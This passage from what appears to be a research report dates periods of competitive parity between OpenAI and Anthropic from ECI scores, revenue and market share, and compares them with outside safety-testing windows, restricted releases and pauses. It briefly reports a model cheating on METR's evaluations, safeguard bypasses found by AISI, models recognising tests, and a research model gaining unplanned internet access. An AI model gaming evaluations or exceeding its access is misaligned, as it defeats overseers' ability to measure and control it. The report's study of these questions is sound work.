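Raman and colleagues also found that models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70% of tokens. This suggests that usage favours strong models, but 150 points is a wide band. The leader would win about 70% of votes against a model at the bottom of the band, and in March 2026 the band included DeepSeek. The best two labs could therefore have only a modest share of tokens even if most tokens went to models in the band.

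### Levels and changes

A lab that is ahead but losing customers quickly may feel more pressure than one that has shared the market equally with a rival for years. In February 2026 OpenAI was still 10 points ahead of Anthropic on Ramp's index, so they wouldn't count as close by most thresholds. But OpenAI's adoption had just fallen by 1.5 points, the largest monthly drop Ramp had recorded for any AI company, and Anthropic's had risen by 4.9. The gap had shrunk by 6.4 points in a month. At that rate it would close in about seven weeks, in mid-April, and Anthropic did take the lead in April.

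OpenAI's managers had good reason to worry in February, but a five-point threshold would not start the parity period until March. Researchers can account for this delay by dividing the gap by the speed at which it is closing to estimate how soon the rival will catch up.

The third quarter of 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters, while its lead in dollars grew from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion. Yet The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) described OpenAI as regaining momentum while Anthropic's growth slowed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had struggled. Anthropic's quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%. OpenAI had doubled its business revenue in three months, which mattered to Anthropic because it depends on business customers.

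Anthropic also seems to have felt less secure than its revenue would suggest. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its AI. A researcher who assumed that the revenue leader was free to slow down would overlook this concern.

### How slowly customers follow better models

heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that Menlo traced Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It took 22 months from then for Anthropic to pass OpenAI on Ramp's index and in run rate. OpenAI had retaken the ECI lead after only 84 days, so for most of that time Anthropic was gaining customers without having the highest-scoring model.

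Customers may respond faster to a product that does something newly useful than to a lead on a general index. You and Bye suggest that revenue surged because coding agents became good enough around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That model never led the ECI, but Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue run rate less than five months after its release.

Labs also lose customers for reasons that have little to do with their models' abilities. Asplund reported that high demand for Claude Opus 4.6 hurt its performance and led Anthropic to tighten usage limits, which sent developers back to OpenAI. Sacra cites a Forbes report that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

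Market share is a poor proxy for capability, especially for dating when one lab's models caught up with another's. It is better evidence of what worried a lab's sales staff and investors, provided that researchers choose a measure closely related to that worry.

A crossover also doesn't show how long two labs stayed close. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic grew so quickly that the companies' run rates were probably within 10% of each other for only about two weeks. On Ramp's index they were less than five points apart in March, in April and again in the summer. The dates at which Anthropic caught up differ even more:

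| Measure | Whom it covers | When Anthropic drew level with or passed OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer users | Users of each lab's apps | Not by August 2026 |
| Menlo Ventures' surveys | Business and technical decision-makers | By July 2025; clearly by November 2025 |
| a16z's survey | Chief information officers | Not by about the end of 2025 |
| Run rate | All paying customers | March–April 2026 |
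| Ramp AI Index | American businesses that use Ramp | April 2026 |
| Quarterly revenue | All paying customers | April–June 2026 |

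## Turning a series of gaps into dated periods

Whichever measure researchers choose, they can turn its gaps into dated parity periods with the same six steps:

1. Choose whose gap to measure: two named labs, whichever two labs are in front, or a whole group.
2. Decide which models count, and date each one by the day the public could use it.
3. Download all the scores at once, and work out each lab's best score so far on every date.
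4. Subtract one lab's series from the other's.
5. Choose how small the gap must be for a parity period to start, and how large it must become for the period to end.
6. Choose a minimum length, and drop any period that is shorter.

A weaker new model doesn't change a lab's best-so-far series. For example, when GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 with a score of 149.84, OpenAI's best score stayed at the 150.48 that GPT-5 Pro had already reached. Each series therefore rises in steps, and the gap between two labs can change only on a day when one of them releases its best model yet.

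### OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2025 to June 2026

The table below applies the first four steps to OpenAI and Anthropic, using the scores that Epoch AI published with data up to June 2026. It starts with the release of GPT-5 and leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which has no score.

| Date | New best model | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Gap | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
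| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 144.34 | 5.66 | 53 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150.00 | 146.85 | 3.15 | 8 |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | 146.85 | 3.63 | 48 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.48 | 149.62 | 0.86 | 17 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 149.62 | 5.10 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.85 | 155.55 | 0.30 | 28 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 155.55 | 2.36 | 42 |
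| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 157.91 | 156.31 | 1.60 | 7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 156.31 | 4.98 | 35 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 161.29 | 158.27 | 3.02 | 12 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 161.29 | 161.00 | 0.29 | still open |

A threshold of two points gives three finished parity periods, of 17, 28 and 7 days, and a fourth that began on 9 June. With a threshold of three points, the March gap of 2.36 also counts as parity, so 5 February to 23 April becomes one period of 77 days. With a threshold of six points, the labs were at parity throughout.

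The gap narrows whenever Anthropic launches and widens when OpenAI does, except on 5 February, when both launched. Whether a launch counts as happening at parity can therefore depend on whether a researcher uses the gap on launch day or the day before. With a two-point threshold for parity, four of Anthropic's six launches after GPT-5 and one of OpenAI's five count if the researcher uses the launch-day gap. None of Anthropic's and three of OpenAI's count if the researcher uses the previous day's gap.

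The gap on the day before a release is the better choice for a study of caution, though the gap when testing began would be better still. Claude Fable 5 brought Anthropic to within 0.29 points of OpenAI, but the gap between the two labs' public models was at least three points while Anthropic was deciding how long to test the new model.

### Leaving out the Pro models

OpenAI's Pro models cost more than its ordinary ones, so a researcher interested in what most customers could buy might leave them out. Without them, OpenAI's best score is 150.00 from August, 153.75 from 11 December, 155.85 from 5 February, 156.22 from 5 March and 158.63 from 23 April.

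At two points, the finished periods now last 17, 77 and 12 days. On 9 June, a parity period begins if the Pro models are included, because Anthropic has nearly caught up, but one ends if they are excluded, because Anthropic has moved 2.37 points ahead.

The next table gives the results for six thresholds. Each total is the number of days at parity out of the 306 between 7 August 2025 and 9 June 2026.

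| Threshold | Periods, all models | Total | Periods, no Pro models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17 and 28 days; open from 9 June | 45 | 17, 77 and 12 days | 106 |
| 2 points | 17, 28 and 7 days; open from 9 June | 52 | 17, 77 and 12 days | 106 |
| 3 points | 17 and 77 days; open from 9 June | 94 | 17 days; open from 5 February | 141 |
| 4 points | 73 and 77 days; open from 28 May | 162 | 73 days; open from 5 February | 197 |
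| 5 points | 73 days; open from 5 February | 197 | open from 29 September | 253 |
| 6 points | open from 7 August | 306 | open from 7 August | 306 |

Depending on the row, the two companies were at parity for 15% to 100% of the time. At two points, removing a few expensive models roughly doubles the total time at parity. In every row, the companies were at parity from 24 November to 11 December and for the four weeks from 5 February.

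Small changes in the threshold can also shift the dates. The gap on 28 May was 3.02 points, so the latest period starts that day with a threshold of 3.1 and twelve days later, on 9 June, with a threshold of 3.0.

### A close race for second place

In the late November period, OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a point apart, but they were competing for second place. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November with a score of 153.43, almost three points ahead of OpenAI.

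On 11 December OpenAI moved 1.29 points ahead of Google, while Anthropic fell 5.10 points behind OpenAI. For the next eight weeks the top two labs were at parity, using a two-point threshold, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. The finished periods of parity between first and second place, whichever labs held those places, run from 11 December to 5 March (84 days) and from 16 to 23 April (7 days).

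The gap between the top two labs is the right one for testing the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the next team. The gap between a fixed pair is more useful for studying how those two companies react to each other. For theories about a crowded field, researchers could require three labs, including the leader, to be within two points of the top score. That happened only from 19 February to 5 March, when OpenAI had 155.85, Anthropic 155.55 and Google 155.07.

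### The same dates in a later table

All the gaps so far come from one version of the scores. Epoch AI later published a table using data from 1 September 2026, and some of the gaps are different:

| Date | Gap in the June table | Gap in the September table |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 5 February 2026 | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| 5 March | 2.36 | 3.57 |
| 16 April | 1.60 | 2.62 |
| 9 June | 0.29 | 0.77, with Anthropic ahead |

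With a two-point threshold, the seven-day period in April disappears. With a three-point threshold, the 77-day period breaks up because the gap from 5 March is now too large. A three-point threshold in the September table gives the same periods as a two-point threshold in the June table.

The newest period is better supported. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro swapped places twice between the scores ProPakistani reported at the launch and the September table, but the labs were within about a point of each other each time. Neither lab improved on its best score before 1 September, so this period lasted at least 84 days, longer than any finished period between the two labs.

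Scores differ between versions, which is a reason to check several versions separately but never to combine them. Lee reported 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, a gap of two points. By late October, Mantell and Stewart had them at 169 and 166, a gap of three. Combining the newer score for Astra with the older one for Fable 5.1 would give a gap of five.

For the same reason, extending the worked example to December 2026 with figures from news reports is unsafe. On 11 November, in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Subtracting October's 169 suggests that Anthropic briefly led by five points, but some of that difference could come from recalculation. A researcher would need to download every score again on the same day.

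The method can change as well as the data. Epoch AI has moved to Bayesian statistics, which estimate a range of plausible values for every score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new calculation can't handle results of exactly 0% or 100%, so it treats a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Researchers should therefore keep a copy of the scores they use and record the download date.

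### Ignoring brief changes

With a single threshold, a gap that hovers around two points produces a string of short periods. Using separate thresholds for starting and ending a period avoids this. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching at 20.

Suppose a parity period starts when the gap falls below two points and ends only when it rises above three. In the June table, a period starts on 5 February. The gap rises to 2.36 on 5 March, which isn't enough to end the period, so it continues until 23 April. It lasts 77 days, and the other finished period lasts 17. A lab that briefly falls 2.4 points behind probably doesn't change its plans, so this rule seems more realistic than ending the period and starting a new one.

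Two thresholds don't fully solve the problem of recalculated scores. In the September table, the gap from 5 March is above three points, so the same rule ends the period after 28 days.

Economists who date recessions face a similar problem, because output can dip for a month without a recession. A standard procedure that Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published in 1971 rejects any expansion or contraction shorter than five months, and any full cycle shorter than fifteen. Setting minimum lengths is also useful for AI labs, but these minimums are too long. No finished period in the worked example lasted even three months, so a five-month minimum would remove them all.

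A better minimum would be the time a lab needs to notice that a rival is close and change a decision. Nobody has measured this, but a week is almost certainly too short. Four weeks seems a reasonable assumption, but the period from 5 February to 5 March lasts exactly 28 days, so a minimum of 30 days would remove it.

A fixed minimum length can also exclude important periods. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates American recessions has no such minimum. It counted the two-month downturn from February to April 2020 as a recession because it was so deep and widespread. For AI labs, a researcher might keep a short period if there is direct evidence that a company reacted to it, but should then look equally hard for such evidence in the other periods.

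Some researchers may also want to ignore short interruptions, and then it matters whether the ruleıjoins nearby periods or drops short ones first. For example, the two-point periods of 28 and 7 days in early 2026 are 42 days apart. If the rule first joins periods less than 45 days apart, they become one period of 77 days. If it first drops periods shorter than two weeks, only the 28-day period remains.

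### How to justify a threshold

Measurement error gives a lower limit. In the September table GPT-5 has a score of exactly 150 by definition, so the range for any other model also describes its distance from GPT-5. The 90% ranges for three of Anthropic's models are:

| Model | GPT-5's lead | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.6 | 3.8 to 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | −2.7 to 2.0 |

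The error is roughly two points either way. When Anthropic's best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the data couldn't show whether it was within two points of GPT-5, or even within four. A threshold much below two points would mostly pick up noise.

Most pairs of models don't include GPT-5, and their ranges can't simply be subtracted because the errors overlap. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method allows direct comparisons between models. The method normally produces 4,000 versions of the whole scale, each plausible given the benchmark results. Someone with access to all of them could count how many put two labs within two points of each other on a given day. If 3,200 did, the chance of parity that day would be 80%, which is more informative than a yes or no.

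As with Arena's ratings, measurement error can't show which differences matter. Statisticians use the term "region of practical equivalence" for the range of differences too small to matter. The evaluma software guide *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective* gives the example of two models that score 85.14% and 85.13%.

A gap of two ECI points is much larger than that. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model with 147 points should score about 10 percentage points higher than one with 145 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about four higher on WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems. Customers might notice the ARC-AGI difference, but that doesn't show that a lab's managers would delay a safety test because of it.

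A second approach counts a gap as small if it is no larger than a typical improvement. After GPT-5, OpenAI and Anthropic raised their own best scores a combined eleven times by 9 June, and the median increase was 2.5 points in both the June and September tables. A lab within 2.5 points can usually draw level with its next launch, unless its rival launches something better first. This approach fits theories in which the danger comes from the chance of being overtaken. But the typical increase should come from launches before the period under study. Otherwise the same launches determine both the gaps and the definition of a small gap.

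The approach closest to the race models starts with precautions. The threshold is the amount of progress a rival would make while the leader carried out a particular safety measure. The frontier rose by 14 ECI points a year over the two years to June 2026, and perhaps by 25 a year late in 2026:

| Time the measure takes | Threshold at 14 points a year | Threshold at 25 points a year |
|---|---|---|
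| 30 days (outside comments on Anthropic's risk reports) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay announced in November 2026) | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 6.3 |

This is the best of the three justifications for a study of caution, because it is based on what the lab would lose by being careful. At 14 points a year, however, a six-week delay amounts to 1.6 points, which is less than the measurement error. The ECI therefore cannot reliably show whether a lab could have tested for six more weeks without falling behind, but it is more reliable for delays of three months or more.

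One advantage of setting thresholds in points rather than months is that two points should in theory mean the same difference in capability in 2023 as in 2026, because Epoch AI describes its scale as linear. But Epoch AI may revisit the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A study could guard against this by defining a two-point threshold as a tenth of the distance between those two models.

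### The 80% rule

Political scientists already use a threshold for parity between countries. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, holds that major wars are most likely when a rising country catches up with the dominant one. Researchers who use the theory usually say that parity begins when the challenger has 80% of the dominant country's power, often measured by the size of its economy, and ends when the challenger is 20% ahead.

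This rule would be meaningless on the ECI, because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 points in the June table, and 80% of that is 129.03. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 129.25, so it would be at parity with a model released 17 months later.

The rule does work for quantities with a true zero, such as revenue. In March 2026 Anthropic's run rate was $19 billion and OpenAI's was about $24–25 billion, which put Anthropic at 76–79% of OpenAI's level. In April Anthropic was at 125%. The companies must have been at parity at some point in between, but a researcher with one figure a month would not see it.

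This standard also works for METR's time horizons. If the trailing lab's horizon is 80% as long as the leader's, the gap is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks at the pace METR reported in November 2026. The standard is therefore much stricter for AI labs than for countries, which can take decades to move from 80% to 120%.

If a researcher borrows the rule, nobody can accuse them of choosing 80% to suit the AI data. But 80% has no special connection to testing or release decisions, so it is better as a check on another threshold than as the main one.

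### Letting the data choose the dates

Change-point methods look for dates when the average level of a series shifted, which avoids having to choose a threshold. The simplest kind tries every possible date, calculates one average before it and another after it, and picks the date where the two averages fit the data best. More elaborate versions allow several breaks, with a penalty for each one to prevent too many.

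The eleven gaps in the June table are too few to divide into dated periods. If each gap counts once, the best single break is on 29 September 2025. It explains 24% of the variation, and even that could easily be due to chance. Breaks on 24 November, 5 February and 9 June each explain 19–20%. The four dates span more than eight months, so the method gives little guidance on when the labs became close.

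Using the gap on each of the 306 days instead would repeat the same ten values many times, because the gap changes only at launches. The method would then find breaks at most of the launches, with misleadingly high confidence.

More frequent data wouldn't help much either. Arena collects votes every day, which makes each model's rating more precise, but the gap between two labs' best models still changes mainly when one of the labs releases a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic together improve on their best models about a dozen times a year. A change-point method needs several values on each side of a break to estimate the two averages, so it could find a shift that lasted a year or more, such as the end of GPT-4's long lead, but it has little chance of finding a four-week period of parity.

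These methods also detect changes in the gap, which don't necessarily mean parity. A fall from nine points to five would produce a clear break, even though the labs would still be far apart.

### Deciding before looking

Since no threshold is clearly right, a study should report results for several. For OpenAI and Anthropic, two to four points would be a sensible range, because two points is about the size of the measurement error and four is slightly more than three months of progress at 14 points a year. The study should report each result with and without the Pro models, and for the top two labs as well as the fixed pair.

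Researchers should choose this range before they see any data on testing times or delayed releases. The earlier table has five thresholds below six points and two sets of models, which makes ten ways to date the same ten months. If there were no real link between parity and caution, and each version independently had a 5% chance of showing a false one, the chance of at least one false link would be about 40%. The versions overlap, so the true chance is lower but still well above 5%.

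Naming one main threshold in advance would help, as long as results for the others appear beside it. If a study finds shorter testing windows during parity with a three-point threshold but not with two or four, the result probably depends on one or two launches, and readers should be able to see which.

For the years up to 2026, a promise to choose the rules in advance has limited value, because anyone who follows the industry already knows roughly which releases were rushed and which were delayed. One solution is to have someone date the periods from a saved copy of the scores, without seeing the caution data, while someone else records how long each model was tested, without seeing the periods. For launches from 2027 onward, researchers can publish the rules beforehand.

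The number of periods should appear next to the number of days, because the number of days alone can overstate how much data there is. In the June table, a two-point threshold gives 52 finished days at parity, but they come from only three periods, one of which lasted a week. A lab that decided to hurry in February may have made that decision only once.

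## How the choice of measure changes conclusions about caution

Researchers can draw conclusions about caution from the gaps between labs only by comparing those gaps with what the labs did. The best-documented sign of caution is the testing window, the time outside evaluators had with a model before its release. Other signs include pauses and restricted releases. Whether these signs support the race prediction depends on how researchers measure closeness and, even more, on which day's gap they use.

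### How long outside testers had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows that developers or testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the searching and miclchen spot-checked the results. The table below relies on the passages miclchen quotes from METR's reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it uses the day-by-day account from METR, and for GPT-5.6 it uses OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

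| Model | Released | Outside tester | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week |
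| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (preview), 9 July (general) | four private firms | 23 days before the preview, 36 before general release |

Two older OpenAI models had longer preparation but no stated window. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before launch. Later models also had outside tests, such as AISI's cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the table can include only models with a known window.

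Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. GPT-5 just meets that standard if we count the days of access, because METR received its first version of the model on 10 July, 20 weekdays before the release. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, so the work itself took less time. The four firms that tested GPT-5.6 had 17 weekdays before the preview and 26 before general release. Every other window in the table is shorter than 20 business days, including AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6.

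A short window isn't always a sign of carelessness. The 20 days in the AEF-1 standard, which miclchen also quotes, apply only to "substantially novel systems", and METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement.

But the stated length can also make the developer look more cautious than it was. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. The main results come from runs after that notice, so METR had about two days to produce the preliminary versions of them. The evaluator Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments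 would take a significant amount of time.

METR (2026) had unusually deep access to Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, including its unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards, but the model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure it reliably. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. AISI found ways to bypass the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the bypasses AISI reported, then launched the model even though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A long testing window gives testers more time to find problems, but its length doesn't show how a lab weighed what they found.

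By July 2026 some testers were openly complaining, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article also mentions the cost of computing power, limits on shared access and models that recognise tests, so competition is only one possible cause. In April 2025 the Financial Times had reported shrinking test times at OpenAI, but GPT-5, which came later, got the longest METR window in the table.

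### Which day's gap to use

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 5.10 ECI points behind OpenAI's. The next day both companies released new models, and the gap fell to 0.30. A researcher who uses the gap after the releases will record that Anthropic gave AISI three working days when it was level with its rival, as the race theory predicts. A researcher who uses the gap from the day before will record that Anthropic was well behind when it gave AISI those three days.

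The table below gives three gaps for each release, calculated from scores that Epoch AI published with data up to June 2026. Each gap is the releasing lab's distance from the leading lab or, if the releasing lab was in the lead, from the runner-up.

| Model | When testing began | Day before release | Release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.9 behind | 0.9 behind | 6.6 ahead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 behind | 8.4 behind | 0.9 behind |
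| GPT-4.5 | 3.0 ahead | 0.9 ahead | 0.9 ahead |
| o3 | 2.2 behind | 2.2 behind | 2.2 ahead |
| GPT-5 | level | level | 2.9 ahead |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 behind | 5.7 behind | 3.2 behind |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3.4 ahead | 3.0 behind | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 behind | 6.6 behind | 3.8 behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.1 behind | 5.1 behind | 0.3 behind |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 ahead | 1.6 ahead | 5.0 ahead |
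| GPT-5.6 | 3.0 ahead | 0.3 ahead | – |

(The first column assumes that METR started on GPT-4.5 before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and on o3 no earlier than 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. If METR started on o3 before that, the gap was 0.9.)

With a threshold of two points, three releases count as close on release day, five on the day before and two when testing began. Claude Opus 4.6 is close only on release day. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are close only on the day before, because Anthropic improved on its best model between the start of testing and OpenAI's release. For GPT-5.5, that improvement came a week after SecureBio had finished testing, and for GPT-5.6 it came while the private firms were still testing.

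The gap when testing began is the best of the three measures for studying how long a lab tests. Even measuring the gap on the day before release can be too late. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, four days after METR had sent OpenAI its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Google's release moved OpenAI from first place to second, but it can't have shortened a test that was already over. It could still have affected the launch date, so the gap on the day before release is reasonable for a study of launches.

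However, a lab knows more than the public scores when testing begins, because it has the new model. In January, Anthropic probably expected Claude Opus 4.6 to score slightly above OpenAI's best public model, though it couldn't have known that OpenAI would release GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. A researcher could therefore compare the model under test with the best public rival at the time. By that comparison, Anthropic was 0.8 points ahead when it gave AISI three days to test the model.

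### The same releases under four measures

The next table sorts the eleven releases by four measures of closeness. For the ECI, "close" means within two points when testing began. For the matching lag, it means another lab matched the leading model of the time within 90 days of its release. For Arena, it means the top two labs were within 25 points of each other in the nearest available month, and a dash marks releases with no such comparison. For market share, it means OpenAI and Anthropic were within five percentage points of each other on Ramp's index of business customers. The first three releases predate the Ramp figures used here, but Anthropic's revenue was then either below a fifth of OpenAI's or not far above a fifth.

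| Model | Testing window | ECI | Matching lag | Arena | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6 days | close | close | – | not close |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 7 days | not close | not close | close | not close |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | not close | not close | close | not close |
| o3 | 15–21 days | not close | close | – | not close |
| GPT-5 | 21 days | close | close | – | not close |
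| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 7 days | not close | not close | – | not close |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 days | not close | close | – | not close |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days | not close | close | – | not close |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | not close | close | close | not close |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 days | not close | close | close | close |
| GPT-5.6 | 23–36 days | not close | not close | – | close |

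No release is close on every measure for which it has an entry. GPT-5.5 is close on three and misses the cutoff on the ECI by only 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the shortest test, is close on two of four measures. Its Arena label comes from March 2026, a month after the release, so the label has the same timing problem as the release-day ECI gap.

If the prediction were right, testing windows would be shorter when labs are close. The medians below exclude GPT-5.6 because its testers were trying to break its safeguards, while most other testers were measuring what a model could do. For these medians, "under a week" is six days and o3's window is 15 days. Using three weeks for o3 instead changes none of them.

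| Measure | Median window when close | Median window when not close |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, release day | 7 days (3 releases) | 8 days (6 releases) |
| ECI, day before release | 7.5 days (4) | 7.5 days (6) |
| ECI, when testing began | 13.5 days (2) | 7.5 days (8) |
| Matching lag | 8 days (7) | 7 days (3) |
| Market share | 8 days (1) | 7 days (9) |

Only the gap on release day gives the predicted result, and the difference is one day. The gap on the day before release gives no difference. The gap at the start of testing gives a large difference in the opposite direction, but the two close releases had windows of 6 and 21 days, so their median is far from both. The table omits Arena because all four releases with an Arena label were close, which leaves nothing to compare them with.

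The matching lag is fragile too. With Epoch AI's September scores, four of the eleven labels change. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are no longer close, and GPT-5.6 becomes close. The medians are then 9 and 7 days, which still do not support the prediction. For o1-preview, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the lag also ends with the release of the model under test, so longer testing would have lengthened the lag and made the labs look further apart.

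A different survey would change the market share column. Menlo Ventures' figures show Anthropic and OpenAI with roughly equal shares in spring 2025, around the release of o3. Using these figures would move a window of at least 15 days into the close group and count further against the prediction.

A more basic problem is that the comparison is partly between two companies. With a threshold of three points on the day before release, all six OpenAI models count as close and all four Anthropic models as not close. The median testing times are 9 and 6.5 days respectively. Labs may test for longer when rivals are close, but OpenAI may equally have given METR more time than Anthropic gave AISI for reasons unrelated to the gap.

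Comparing releases from one company with the same tester avoids this, but leaves very few cases. AISI had three working days to test Anthropic's Opus 4.6, under a week for Sonnet 4.5 and eight days for Opus 4.5. On the day before each release, Anthropic was 5.1, 5.7 and 6.6 points behind the leader, respectively, so smaller gaps went with shorter tests, as the theory predicts. When testing began, the gaps were 5.1, 5.7 and 3.6 points, so the smallest gap went with the longest test. Only the Opus 4.5 gap changed, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro five days after AISI started testing that model.

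### GPT-5's long window

GPT-5 is the most important case against the prediction. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, with the same ECI score as o3, OpenAI's best model in the June table. METR received its first version of GPT-5 the next day. Google was 0.9 points behind, so three labs were within a point of each other when OpenAI began the longest METR test in the record.

OpenAI was also more open than before. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that outside evaluators had much more access than usual, which made the evaluation more meaningful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

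Defenders of the race theory could argue that OpenAI wasn't in a close race. It was far ahead of Anthropic in business customers and revenue, and if it worried mainly about losing those, it had time to test. In the September scores, o3-pro also leads Grok 4 by 0.6 points, which slightly weakens the case for a tie, though the gap is still close by every threshold used here.

A better defence is that OpenAI already had GPT-5. The finished model was 2.9 points ahead of Grok 4, or about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Giving METR four weeks of access would use up less than half of that lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader uses its lead to take precautions in this way, so GPT-5 would support the prediction. This defence requires that OpenAI believed no rival was about to release something better, and there is no public evidence of what its managers believed.

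The same argument makes it harder to explain why METR had only six days with o1-preview. That model scored 5.9 points above Anthropic's best, about twice GPT-5's lead over Grok 4.

### Restricted releases and pauses

Labs can also show caution by limiting who may use a model or by stopping work. OpenAI did both in 2026, at times when it was very close to Anthropic on the ECI.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which R&D World reported began on 26 June with "trusted partners". OpenAI planned to continue testing during the preview, and general release followed 13 days later. Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all keeping their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users. If competition always pushed labs to match the least careful one, at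 least one of the three should have opened its most cyber-capable configuration to everyone.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It was also slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra over cyber risks, and began opening access on 3 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a later, broader pause, in which it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

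The table adds Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest model and applies the same thresholds to the ECI and Ramp's index. For revenue, it uses the 80% rule, under which Anthropic's run rate must be between 80% and 120% of OpenAI's.

| Event in 2026 | ECI | Ramp's index | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | close | close | not close |
| OpenAI's first pause, announced 18 August | close | close | not close |
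| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | borderline | – | depends on the estimate |
| Anthropic's delay, announced 30 November | close | – | probably not close |

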